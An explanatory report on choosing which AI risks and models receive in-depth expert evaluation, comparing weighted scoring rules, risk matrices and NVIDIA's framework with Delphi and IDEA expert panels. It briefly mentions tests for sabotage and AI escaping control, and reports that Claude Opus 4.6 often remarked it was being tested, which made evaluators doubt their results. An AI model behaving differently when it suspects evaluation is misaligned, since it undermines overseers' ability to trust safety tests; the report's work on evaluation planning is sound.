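# Combining scored rankings with expert judgement to decide which AI risks and models get in-depth evaluation

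## The choice to be made and the two ways of making it

An evaluation of an AI model tests what the model can do, or how it tends to behave, to learn whether it could cause harm. Many evaluations need little human work because one program puts questions to the model and another marks the answers. Others need people. In expert red-teaming, specialists in a field such as biology or network security try to get dangerous help from a model or get round its safeguards. In a human uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with ordinary tools such as internet search. In this report, *deep review* means evaluation that relies on this much expert work, and a *candidate* is any risk or model considered for it. There are far more candidates than places, so somebody has to choose which ones get deep review.

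### Why deep review is scarce

In-depth evaluation is slow. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) that human studies take too much time and care to cover every capability of concern. Red-teaming covers more areas than human studies but fewer than automated tests, and testers usually try each scenario only once.

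There are also few people to do in-depth evaluations. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (October 2026) reported that the largest laboratories turn to "a handful of small third-party groups" for support. One of these is METR, which measures how far models can act on their own. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six evaluation reports dated between April 2025 and September 2026. That undercounts METR's work, since its staff also review developers' own risk assessments, but six is few given how often companies release models.

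Time is also a constraint, because outside evaluators usually see a model only shortly before the public does. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators often get much less, and that those outside Anthropic who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week. It argues that with three weeks or less, evaluators can find the obvious vulnerabilities but usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat the ones that failed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records two to three weeks of continuous access in an entry that covers OpenAI's GPT-5. UK AISI tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 for signs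 of sabotage over just three working days, according to the report that Anthropic published with the model in February 2026.

Evaluators' access may improve. Anthropic and OpenAI have both pledged to place independent evaluators inside their companies, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that Apollo, another of the small evaluation groups, has taken steps towards that role. But embedded evaluators would ease the shortage of time by occupying more of the specialists, so in-depth evaluation would still have to be rationed.

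### Choosing risks and choosing models

Deciding what to evaluate involves two decisions. One is which risks to build and run evaluations for, such as mass manipulation, help with biological weapons, or AI agents that escape human control. The other is which models to examine in depth.

UK AISI chooses risks and models separately, and its criteria for choosing one would not help with choosing the other. In choosing risks, its staff looked for the greatest potential harm, areas where a government has expertise that others lack, and work that nobody else was already doing. In choosing models, they looked for systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones. One way they identified these in advance was by the amount of computing power used in training, though they acknowledged that this proxy could miss dangerous systems.

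Risks are also chosen before models. UK AISI's staff design, review and approve an evaluation before the model arrives, so that they can run it at once. The choice of risks has therefore settled which tests exist before anyone asks whether a particular model deserves in-depth evaluation. If nobody built a test for manipulation, picking the right model will not reveal that it manipulates people. A mistake about risks thus affects the evaluation of every model that arrives, whereas a mistake about one model may affect only that model.

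Nobody can sensibly rank a list that mixes risks with models, because "help with nerve agents" and "the new open-weight model from a small laboratory" have no common scale. Pairing each risk with each model gives proper candidates for evaluation, but too many to review in depth. Eight risks and twelve models make 96 pairs, so an institute with room for five in-depth reviews must turn down 91.

### The size of a risk and the worth of a test

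The order of testing should not simply follow danger, because the most dangerous risk may already be understood well enough to act on. A town that already knows its bridge is unsafe, for example, should close the bridge rather than commission a third survey of it. A ranking made to guide risk reduction is therefore the wrong ranking to guide testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that risk managers rank their risk-reduction efforts in order to allocate resources. The field also has a stage called "risk evaluation", in which managers judge how significant a risk is and whether to accept it or reduce it.

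A test matters insofar as seeing its result first improves people's decisions on average. Decision theory calls this improvement the value of information. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) applies the idea to a company that evaluates an AI agent after deploying it. It defines the value of a round of evaluation as the fall in expected loss, including repair costs, when the company chooses its repairs after seeing the results rather than before. If the company cannot change its repairs in response, the evaluation is worth nothing, however large or frequent, and the company loses whatever it spent on it. More generally, a finding has no value exactly when the best response would be the same under every finding. This is a result about the logic of decisions, which Zhang and Esposito did not estimate from data and did not need to.

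An example with invented numbers shows how much the value of a test can differ from the size of a risk. A developer is about to release a model and worries that it may have two dangerous capabilities. For each capability, a safeguard that costs 20 units would remove the danger completely, and a perfect test would show whether the model has the capability.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model has the capability | 90% | 10% |
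| Loss if it does and there is no safeguard | 1,000 | 100 |
| Expected loss with no safeguard | 900 | 10 |
| Best choice without a test | add the safeguard | leave it out |
| Expected cost without a test | 20 | 10 |
| Expected cost with a perfect test | 18 | 2 |
| Value of the test | 2 | 8 |

The expected harm from risk A is ninety times that from risk B, but the test for A is worth only a quarter as much. The developer should add the safeguard against A even without a test, so testing helps only in the one case in ten where it shows that the safeguard is unnecessary, which saves 20 units. Without the test for B, the developer would release the model with no safeguard against B, so that test can prevent a disaster. If each test takes up specialist time worth 5 units, only the test for B is worth running.

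Now suppose that evaluators have a few days instead of a few weeks, and that the hurried test misses the capability half the time. For B the value drops from 8 to 4, which no longer covers the cost. For A it drops to zero, because even after a clean result there is an 82% chance that the capability is there, so the developer adds the safeguard whatever the test finds. A weak test of a grave risk can therefore be useless, and evaluators can often tell this in advance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that, given a harm rate, a sample size and a standard of evidence, a laboratory can calculate before the test whether the result could support a claim of safety.

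Severity still raises the value of a test when its result could change the decision. If the chance of A had been 1% and the safeguard had cost 50 units, the developer would have left the safeguard out, and a perfect test would have been worth 9.5 units, more than the one for B. The value of a test also has to be weighed against its cost. *Which LLM for Which Work?* (2026), which is about choosing models for commercial tasks, likewise requires that better information change a deployment valuable enough to pay for the measurement.

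Evaluation findings may not change anyone's decisions. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, looked at what companies did after outside evaluators published their findings. Of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. I don't think this shows that most such tests had little value to the companies' decisions, because the study counted only mitigations that a company had publicly tied to the finding, and companies may fix things quietly. Governments also use evaluations to prepare, and the study found some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 findings that it could trace, though only one case involved binding action. Still, anyone choosing what gets in-depth evaluation should ask who would act differently because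 of the results, and how, and be wary if they can't name anyone.

A low rank also does not mean that a candidate is safe. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026), which proposes a rule for dividing a testing budget among scenarios, warns that a scenario with few trials is merely "unexamined".

### Scores, experts and overrides

An institute cannot calculate the value of information for real candidates, because nobody has the numbers in the table for them. The value of information is still the aim of setting priorities, and in practice there are two ways to approximate it.

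The first is a *scored ranking*. Its designers pick several *criteria*, features on which they score every candidate, such as the severity of the harm or the number of people it could reach. They give each criterion a *weight*, which sets how much a given difference on it counts relative to differences on the others. A fixed rule turns the scores into an order, and a *cut-off*, either a minimum score or a number of places, determines which candidates get in-depth evaluation. People use judgement to choose the criteria and weights and to assign the scores, such as when they decide whether a risk is a three or a four on severity. In a pure scored ranking, they use no further judgement once the scores are in.

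The alternative is *expert deliberation*, in which specialists discuss the candidates and choose among them. They may consider things that aren't on any list of criteria, and they can disagree about what matters as well as about the facts.

A *hybrid* uses both. In the simplest version, staff compute the ranking, then a panel reviews it and may depart from it. An *override* is any change the panel makes to the selection that would follow from the scores alone. It is upward if it adds a candidate and downward if it removes one. Suppose there are two places and four models, which score 82, 74, 71 and 40. By score alone, the places go to the models at 82 and 74. If the panel replaces the model at 74 with the one at 71, it makes both an upward and a downward override. When the number of places is fixed, adding a candidate means removing another, so the case for an addition is always also a case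 against another candidate.

An override is a decision not to follow the rule's result in a particular case, without changing the rule or the scores. Changing the weights for next year is not an override, because the new rule applies to every candidate, and correcting a score that someone entered wrongly is not one either.

### What each side would say

Advocates of scoring argue first that it is consistent, because the same scores give the same order whoever is in the room. Human judgement varies more. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, and two reviewers who rated the same batches of recordings differed by 0.79 standard deviations. That is more than the 0.53 by which the agent improved over the whole period, so a change of reviewer could hide real progress. Advocates would add that a developer can see which criterion led to its model being picked, and challenge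 it. They would also say that scores are hard to manipulate, since a company that wants its model left alone has to get someone to change a number on the record, which is riskier than a quiet word with the chair of a panel. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) give this side some support in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. They worry that regulators without a method for deciding when an evaluation is warranted have more room for value judgements, which increases the risk of protecting people too little or burdening companies too much.

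The reviewers in the interview study, however, were already using a rubric with nine families of items, and they still disagreed. A fixed rule guarantees that equal scores get equal treatment, but if the scores depend on who filled them in, the ranking will too.

Advocates of expert judgement start with what the scoring criteria leave out. When Apollo tested Claude Opus 4.6, its testers saw nothing egregious in early trials, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that they doubted further results would mean much without substantial new experiments. They expected those experiments to take a long time, so they gave no formal assessment. A ranking by severity and reach would have put the model near the top and kept it there. It took people who had watched the model to see that the planned test would teach them little and so had a low value of information.

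Experts may also see that the list of candidates is wrong. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because it arose much earlier in development. A ranking limited to models about to be released would leave that model out. Mougan and colleagues hold that no single metric can compare the information evaluations provide, because an evaluation can be informative about one aspect of a risk and poor on another. They add that someone has to make a value judgement where the evidence is incomplete.

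The same paper thus supports both sides. Expert judgement is needed where no adequate measure exists, but it does harm where it replaces measures that would have worked. A panel about to overrule a score will nearly always believe it is in the first situation. Research comparing statistical with expert prediction gives some reason to doubt that belief, but a panel that could never depart from the score could not correct for anything the score's designers failed to foresee. When should a panel be allowed to change the ranking?

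## How a multi-criterion score is built and where it misleads

A panel has most reason to change a ranking when the ranking is faulty, so it helps to know how people build rankings and where faults arise. The standard method is multi-criteria decision analysis, which governments use well outside AI. The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) limits the method to cutting a long list of options to a short one, which civil servants must then examine with cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. Choosing candidates for in-depth evaluation is similar, since the score only determines what gets a closer look.

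### Choosing criteria and scales

The first step is to choose the criteria. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a 2009 manual that has since been replaced, suggests asking what would distinguish a good choice from a bad one, then keeping the list as short as a sound decision allows. Six to twenty criteria is typical. People must be able to judge every candidate on every criterion, and no two criteria should measure the same thing. If an institute scored models on both the number of users and the number of countries with access, it would largely count reach twice, and popular models would rank higher without being any more worth testing.

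Designers often have to measure a proxy for what they care about. In the manual's example, a car's safety features are easy to count, but the buyer wants to survive a crash. The computing power that goes into training a model is a similar proxy, which UK AISI has used to spot advanced models.

A higher score on each criterion also has to mean that a test would be more valuable, which may not mean that the danger is greater. If one criterion is doubt about a model's safeguards, a score of 10 should mean that nobody knows whether they work, not that they certainly fail.

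The designers then need a scale for each criterion. The UK government's guide gives the best option on each criterion 100 and the worst 0, and places the rest in between. This is simple, but each score depends on the other candidates, so scores can change when the worst one drops out. An institute that ranks new models every few months would do better with a fixed scale and written definitions of what a 3 or a 7 for reach means. On either scale, steps of equal size must have equal value, because a sum treats them alike. Moving from 2 to 4, for example, must matter as much as moving from 7 to 9.

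### Setting the weights

A criterion's weight has to reflect both how far the options differ on it and how much that difference matters. The UK government's guide forbids setting weights by asking only how important each criterion is. Its example is a family buying a car. Safety is important, but if all the cars on offer are about equally safe, safety can't help the family choose between them and should have little weight.

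*Swing weighting* bases each criterion's weight on how much the swing from its worst to its best position matters. A group gives 100 to the swing that matters most and rates the others against it. Suppose an institute scores models from 0 to 10 on three criteria: capability jump (how far a model surpasses earlier ones), reach (how many people it could affect) and doubt about safeguards. The group decides that going from 0 to 10 matters most on capability jump, and three-quarters as much on each of the other two. The raw weights are 100, 75 and 75, and dividing each by their total of 250 gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

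These weights only make sense with the scales the group had in mind. On the fixed scale, two models that score 7 and 8 for reach differ by 0.3 in their totals. If staff later stretched the scale so that the first model got 0 and the second got 10, the totals would differ by 3. The models themselves would not have changed, so the weight on reach would have to fall to a tenth of its old size relative to the other weights.

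People are bad at making this correction. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports two experiments that compared ways of asking for weights. Participants ignored the range when they rated importance directly, and adjusted for it less than the theory requires when they used swing weighting. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* also found that people adjust too little.

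### Adding up the scores

Once every candidate has its scores, staff combine them with the weights:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is the candidate's score on the first criterion, w₁ is that criterion's weight, and so on for all n criteria. The weights add up to 1. The table applies this formula to six invented models competing for three places, first with the weights above and then with slightly different ones.

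| Model | Capability jump | Reach | Doubt about safeguards | Total with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 7 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| F | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

With the first set of weights, the places go to A, B and C. If the group moves 0.1 of the weight from capability jump to doubt about safeguards, B takes the lead, and A, C and D tie at 6.7 for the two remaining places, a tie the formula can't break.

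C scores two points higher than D on capability jump, and D scores two points higher than C on reach. They tie on doubt, so its weight doesn't affect the choice between them. C wins if capability jump has more weight than reach, and D wins if it has less. F can't win a place under any weights, because A, B, C and D all beat it on every criterion.

Small changes in the scores matter as much as small changes in the weights. If a rater gave D an 8 for reach instead of a 7, D would total 6.9 with the first set of weights and take C's place. The UK government's guide seems to contain an accidental example. It shows how a modest change of weights can swap the top two of four options, but the option that moves into first place has a score of 40 on one criterion in an early table and 80 in the later ones, with no explanation. With the 40, it would have stayed in second place.

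### Sums, products and highest scores

A weighted sum is valid only if people can score the candidates on each criterion without knowing their scores on the others. Decision analysts call this condition *mutual preference independence*. In the 2009 manual's example, how much someone enjoys a trifle depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge, so adding up the amounts of each won't predict which trifle they prefer. Morton and Fasolo, in *Behavioural decision theory for MCDA*, warn that criteria that aren't truly independent "can be a serious trap for the unwary analyst".

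The criteria for the six models probably fail this test. Ten million extra users matter a great deal if a model can help people make weapons, but hardly at all if it can do nothing new. A sum adds the same number of points for the extra users in both cases.

If harm requires a capable model, wide reach and weak safeguards together, multiplying the scores makes more sense, because a zero on any criterion then makes the total zero. But multiplication also requires scales on which zero means none at all and 8 means twice as much as 4. A third rule is to take the highest of a candidate's scores, which makes sense if one alarming feature is enough to justify a closer look.

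| Model | Weighted sum | Product | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.2 | 288 | 9 |
| B | 7.0 | 315 | 9 |
| C | 6.8 | 280 | 8 |
| D | 6.6 | 294 | 7 |
| E | 5.6 | 100 | 10 |
| F | 3.3 | 36 | 4 |

A and B get places under all three rules, so the choice of rule only decides the third place. It goes to C if the scores are added, to D if they are multiplied, and to E if only the highest score counts. Multiplying favours D because its scores are even, and using the highest score favours E because one of its scores is extreme.

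The manual offers two simpler remedies when criteria depend on each other. Designers can merge them into one, such as "number of people exposed to a new dangerous capability". They can also set a minimum level on a criterion and reject everything below it. According to the manual, this usually makes the criteria independent, because every remaining candidate is good enough on that criterion for people to judge its other scores separately. Setting a minimum is risky when choosing what to evaluate, because a model rejected for having few users today may have many next month.

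### NVIDIA's framework

In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) describe the method NVIDIA uses to score the risks of its AI models, effective from August 2025. They say that NVIDIA wasn't developing frontier models at the time, so the document is a plan for such models.

In the first stage, staff score a model from 1 to 5 on its capabilities, its intended use and how autonomously it operates. The highest of the three scores becomes the model's category, which determines how much scrutiny the model gets. For categories 1 and 2, the engineering team only has to document its evaluation results. Categories 4 and 5 require a detailed risk assessment, along with approval from the head of a business unit for category 4 or an independent committee for category 5.

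Taking the highest score is reasonable for a filter like this, because a harmless intended use shouldn't cancel out an alarming capability. But it cannot rank the most capable models. NVIDIA puts any model with a wide variety of undefined capabilities in category 5 and defines a frontier model in nearly the same words, so every frontier model starts at 5. NVIDIA can move a model down to 4 by evaluating it for a well-defined use and then restricting it to that use by technical means, but models that remain general stay at 5. An institute with six such models and room to evaluate only three could not use the score to choose among them.

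The second stage scores each hazard separately:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Simkin and colleagues call the three factors likelihood, severity and observability. Frequency is scored from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. Duration, speed of onset, detectability and predictability are each scored 0.5, 1 or 2, so each bracket ranges from 1 to 4 and the whole score from 1 to 64. Hazards that are hard to detect or predict score higher, which would also make sense in a score for choosing tests.

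The formula's biggest fault is that its severity score measures how long a hazard lasts and how fast it arrives, but not how much harm it does. If an AI agent instantly and permanently deletes someone's only copy of a photograph, the severity is 4, the same as for an attack that kills thousands of people. The closest the scoring table comes to measuring the extent of harm is "localized", one of the options for predictability. The formula also underrates slow harms. Simkin and colleagues list the erosion of democratic values among the hazards of frontier models, but even if that damage were permanent, its gradual onset would limit its severity to 2.5.

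Multiplying rough categories can also give the same score to hazards that pose very different risks. A hazard with a very low probability and top marks for severity and observability scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. A highly probable hazard with middling marks scores 4 × 2 × 2 = 16. This tie would be right if a "high" probability were four times a "very low" one and the severe hazard did twice the harm of the middling one. In reality, both gaps could be hundreds or thousands of times wider. Understating the probability gap overrates the unlikely hazard, while understating the severity gap overrates the probable one, so readers can't tell from the score which hazard is overrated.

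The framework's own sample entry, which gives a disinformation hazard a score of 49, doesn't follow the formula either. The formula multiplies two brackets, each equal to 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4, by a frequency from 1 to 4. Its three highest possible scores are therefore 64, 48 and 40, so it can't produce 49, even with rounding. The entry is only a template, and the 49 may be left over from an earlier scale, but it is the document's only example of a hazard score.

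These faults distort comparisons between models and between types of risk. Simkin and colleagues say that such comparisons are what make risk scores useful, and that the exact size of a single score provides little insight. This is a fair defence of rough numbers in general, but not of scores that distort the comparisons. NVIDIA deserves credit for publishing its arithmetic, because nobody outside the company could have checked it otherwise. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), developers' safety frameworks often leave implicit how evaluation results translate into severity and likelihood.

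### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a *risk matrix*, which is cruder than NVIDIA's formula. It is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and each cell has a label such as low, medium or high. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed these grids mathematically and found that typical ones can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He also found that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller of two risks, and that it can do worse than chance when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common.

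A risk matrix can be worse than guessing even when it contains real information. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain how this happens in a grid with two rows and two columns. Frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and risk is frequency times severity. A hazard is rated "medium" if it is high on one scale and low on the other, and "low" if it is low on both. In their example, frequency and severity always add up to 0.75, so worse hazards are rarer. A hazard with a severity of 0.65 then has a frequency of 0.10 and a risk of 0.065, but is rated medium. A hazard with a severity of 0.40 has a frequency of 0.35 and a risk of 0.14, but is rated low. Every medium hazard in this example is a smaller risk than every low one, so ranking them by their ratings is worse than ranking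 them at random.

Vatanpour and colleagues point out that this pattern is common because organisations work hardest to prevent their worst hazards, which makes those hazards rare. AI risks probably follow it too. Chatbots give wrong answers every day, whereas a mass-casualty attack with a model's help would be very rare.

To test how much the flaw matters in practice, Vatanpour and colleagues built a matrix for 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit, mostly using Canadian blood donor data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity were negatively correlated (−0.81), which is the condition Cox warned about. Among the real infections, the matrix never rated a smaller risk above a larger one, but it did put risks that differed a thousandfold in the same category. It ranked risks in the wrong order only when the researchers added data points generated from a curve fitted to the real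 ones. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not drive them.

That is somewhat reassuring, but the frequencies in this test ranged over about six orders of magnitude, and even an imprecise method can separate risks that differ so much. The candidates on either side of a cut-off will usually be much closer together.

### Why crude sums often work

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives a strong reason for a panel to keep the score rather than rely on discussion alone. He reviewed studies in which people predicted an outcome, such as a student's grades, from a handful of numbers, and compared their predictions with weighted sums of the same numbers. Some sums used weights fitted to past data. Others, which he called *improper*, used equal weights, or random weights that counted each criterion in the right direction. The table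 gives the correlations between predictions and outcomes in four of the studies, with 1 being a perfect prediction.

| What people predicted | Judges (average) | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' first-year grades, with students at Illinois as judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
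| The same grades, with students at Oregon as judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the average judge in all four rows and the fitted weights in three. Fitted weights are unreliable when there are few past cases to learn from. The judges' figure in the last row is weak evidence, since Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for that comparison, but the other three rows show the same result.

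Dawes argues that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study he cites, doctors looked at biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw, and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the coded features did. If AI evaluators are similar, they should score each criterion and use a formula to combine the scores.

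Equal weights can also settle an argument. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a bullet with more stopping power, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides were arguing over particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those criteria. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the criteria equally. This identified a bullet that had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it.

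Cox and Dawes are consistent, because Cox's matrices sort hazards into a few bins and lose the differences within each bin, which Dawes's sums keep. Dawes notes that sums with different weights reliably agree only if the criteria aren't negatively correlated. If X and Y are uncorrelated, then X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, so it hardly matters which one you use. But if X and Y have a correlation of −0.8, the same two sums have a correlation of zero, so the ranking depends heavily on the weights.

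The invented models are close to this second case. Without F, which can't win, the correlation between capability jump and doubt about safeguards is −0.82. Criteria also tend to be negatively correlated near any cut-off, because if two candidates have similar totals and one is ahead on capability, it must be behind on something else. Equal weights are therefore good enough to separate strong candidates from hopeless ones, but much less reliable for choosing between close ones.

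Dawes's studies also differ from deep review in that his judges were predicting outcomes that researchers could later check, such as grades. There is no agreed measure of which evaluations were worth doing, so an institute can't easily find out whether its criteria predict anything. Dawes thought a simple sum was still the sensible choice in such cases, provided people know which direction each criterion should count in. He offers an argument for this, but the claim is inherently hard to test.

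### What a better score can fix

Many of these faults can be fixed technically. NVIDIA could include the amount of harm in its severity factor and replace its four frequency marks with estimated probabilities. An institute with six models tied at 5 could score them on a criterion where they differ. Organisations that use a risk matrix can score frequency and severity numerically, multiply the two scores, and use the result to set the category. Vatanpour and colleagues describe a scheme for drinking water in Alberta that works this way and think it probably avoids the worse-than-random errors.

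Only the relative weights of capability jump and reach separate C from D. Better arithmetic can't settle those weights, because they depend on what the institute wants its evaluations to achieve. Nor can it make C's lead of 0.2 meaningful when a one-point disagreement between raters moves a total by 0.3 or 0.4. Real severity scores were just as close in a 2026 Delphi study of AI risks, which surveyed experts in repeated anonymous rounds. A formula also leaves out anything its designers didn't make a criterion. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested, which made Apollo doubt its own results.

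A panel can still use the score to find where its judgement is needed. The UK government's guide ends with a sensitivity analysis, in which staff recalculate the ranking with different weights and scores to see which positions change. Of the six models, B keeps its place under both sets of weights, and F loses under any weights. The panel can therefore skip those two and discuss A, C and D. It can also consider whether E deserves a place despite its low total, since nobody knows whether E's safeguards work.

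## How expert deliberation is structured and what it adds

### What a panel can add

Model E, which came fifth in the invented table despite a 10 for doubt about safeguards, shows what a panel might add. One panellist may know that a hospital is about to install E, which staff didn't know when they scored its reach. Another may know that E and C use the same safeguards, so the institute could learn about both models from one test. A weighted sum can't account for that because it scores each model separately. A third may ask where the 10 came from and learn that E's developer never answered the questionnaire. Someone may also ask why the list leaves out a model that its developer uses only in-house.

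Discussion also catches plain mistakes. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked people to predict how many crown-of-thorns starfish a survey of one part of the Great Barrier Reef would count per two-minute tow. The survey found 0.14. One participant had written 60 by mistake and changed it to 0.6. Another had put the reef in the wrong place and lowered the estimate to 4. Someone else pointed out that the count could depend on how well trained the diver's eye was.

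A panel can propose candidates as well as judge them. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants proposed the issues, scored them privately, discussed them and then scored them again.

### How panels go wrong

An ordinary meeting can waste much of what its members know. According to *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010), groups usually hurry to a decision and follow one line of thought, dominant people have too much influence, and junior or less confident members keep their doubts to themselves. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony argue in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019) that impressions from the first minutes of a discussion weigh heavily on the final decision, and that once a favourite emerges, the team exaggerates its benefits and underestimates its costs. In a selection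 panel, the early impression could come from a first speaker who calls C the obvious choice, or from a printed ranking that puts C third.

Deferring to senior people is risky because seniority doesn't reliably indicate good judgement. Hemming and colleagues found no important correlation between accuracy and either years of experience or self-rated expertise. The most accurate and best-calibrated participants weren't among those their colleagues had recommended.

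Panels also have shared blind spots, and averaging can't remove an error that most members make in the same direction. Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, describe a project in which experts forecast whether five findings in cancer research would hold up when other scientists repeated the experiments. The experts expected success in 73% of their forecasts, but none of the five findings held up.

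Two competent panels may also choose differently. Kahneman and his co-authors report that when several professionals in an organisation judge the same cases, their judgements often differ by 50% or more. Those judgements were made by individuals, and groups should vary less. In the reef study, the accuracy of eight randomly formed groups did vary less than that of individuals. But an institute with one panel can see how much its choices depend on the panel's membership only if it occasionally gives the same candidates to a second panel.

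### The Delphi method

The Delphi method, developed at the American research organisation RAND in the late 1940s, replaces the meeting with a series of anonymous questionnaires. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classical version. Panellists first say which issues matter, and a facilitator turns their answers into numerical questions. Panellists answer these privately. The facilitator then sends everyone the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers, and asks anyone outside that range to explain why. Everyone answers again, and can change their mind without losing face. The rounds continue until the answers settle, usually by the third, and the group's answer is the mean or median of the last round.

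In Rowe and Wright's count of comparative studies, Delphi beat a simple average of judgements from people who never interacted by twelve studies to two, with two ties, and beat ordinary meetings by five to one, with one tie. These counts don't show how large the wins were. Graefe and Armstrong removed two studies from an earlier version of the comparison with meetings because those studies hadn't analysed accuracy on numerical questions. That left three wins, one loss and two ties for Delphi.

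Graefe and Armstrong then ran a cleaner test, an experiment that assigned people to methods at random. They put 227 students into 44 groups, eleven for each of four methods, and asked ten factual questions with percentages as answers. Delphi groups were wrong by 5.62 percentage points on average. Nominal groups, whose members estimate privately, talk, and then estimate privately again, were wrong by 5.92. Prediction markets, in which members trade contracts that pay out according to the right answer, were wrong by 7.07, and ordinary meetings by 7.21. The differences were not statistically significant overall. Delphi did better than meetings on two questions and worse on none.

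The experiment may understate what Delphi offers a real panel. The students had no bosses to defer to, and they all knew roughly the same things, so they had little to tell each other. Graefe and Armstrong expect meetings to do worse where there is a hierarchy and members know different things. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) strongly recommends that AI developers use the Delphi method to judge how likely events are, partly because it combines different viewpoints. But the paper also strongly recommends risk matrices, so its strong recommendation of a method is not evidence that the method is accurate.

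Delphi's main drawback is that it is slow. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study typically takes three to four months. An institute can spend that long choosing which risks to build tests for, but not choosing among models it can access for only a few weeks.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a modified Delphi in which panellists talk to each other. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* describes it for conservation researchers, who often must make decisions without good data.

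Each panellist studies the question alone and gives a lower bound, an upper bound, a best estimate, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the bounds. The facilitator converts all the ranges to the same level of confidence, such as 80%, and shows the group everyone's answers without names. Panellists then discuss what the question means, what the evidence is, and why some answers are high or low. Afterwards, each panellist privately gives a second estimate, and the facilitator averages these. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* explains that averaging the answers, rather than pressing panellists to agree on one, is meant to limit groupthink.

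Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on 14 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, 13 of which they could later check. Seventy-six people gave first estimates, and 58 stayed for the second round. Of the 44 who changed at least one best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. If people judge their uncertainty well, their 80% ranges should contain the truth 80% of the time. The typical group's ranges did so 69% of the time before discussion and 77% after it. The pooled estimates of all 58 people were no better than those of the average group of five to nine, so a panel need not be large.

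Wintle and colleagues tested structured deliberation on 25 findings in social and behavioural science that other researchers had already tried to replicate. Twenty-five people in five groups estimated the chance that each finding had replicated, and their average was on the correct side of 50% for 84% of the findings. The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the estimated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.25. Discussion lowered the score by 0.03 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.04. Of 625 individual estimates, 254 improved, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same.

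People improved only slightly after discussion, and the discussion may not account for all of the improvement. Hemming and colleagues point out that they had no control group, so their participants might have improved just by thinking again. The same doubt applies to the second study, since everyone in it took part in discussion.

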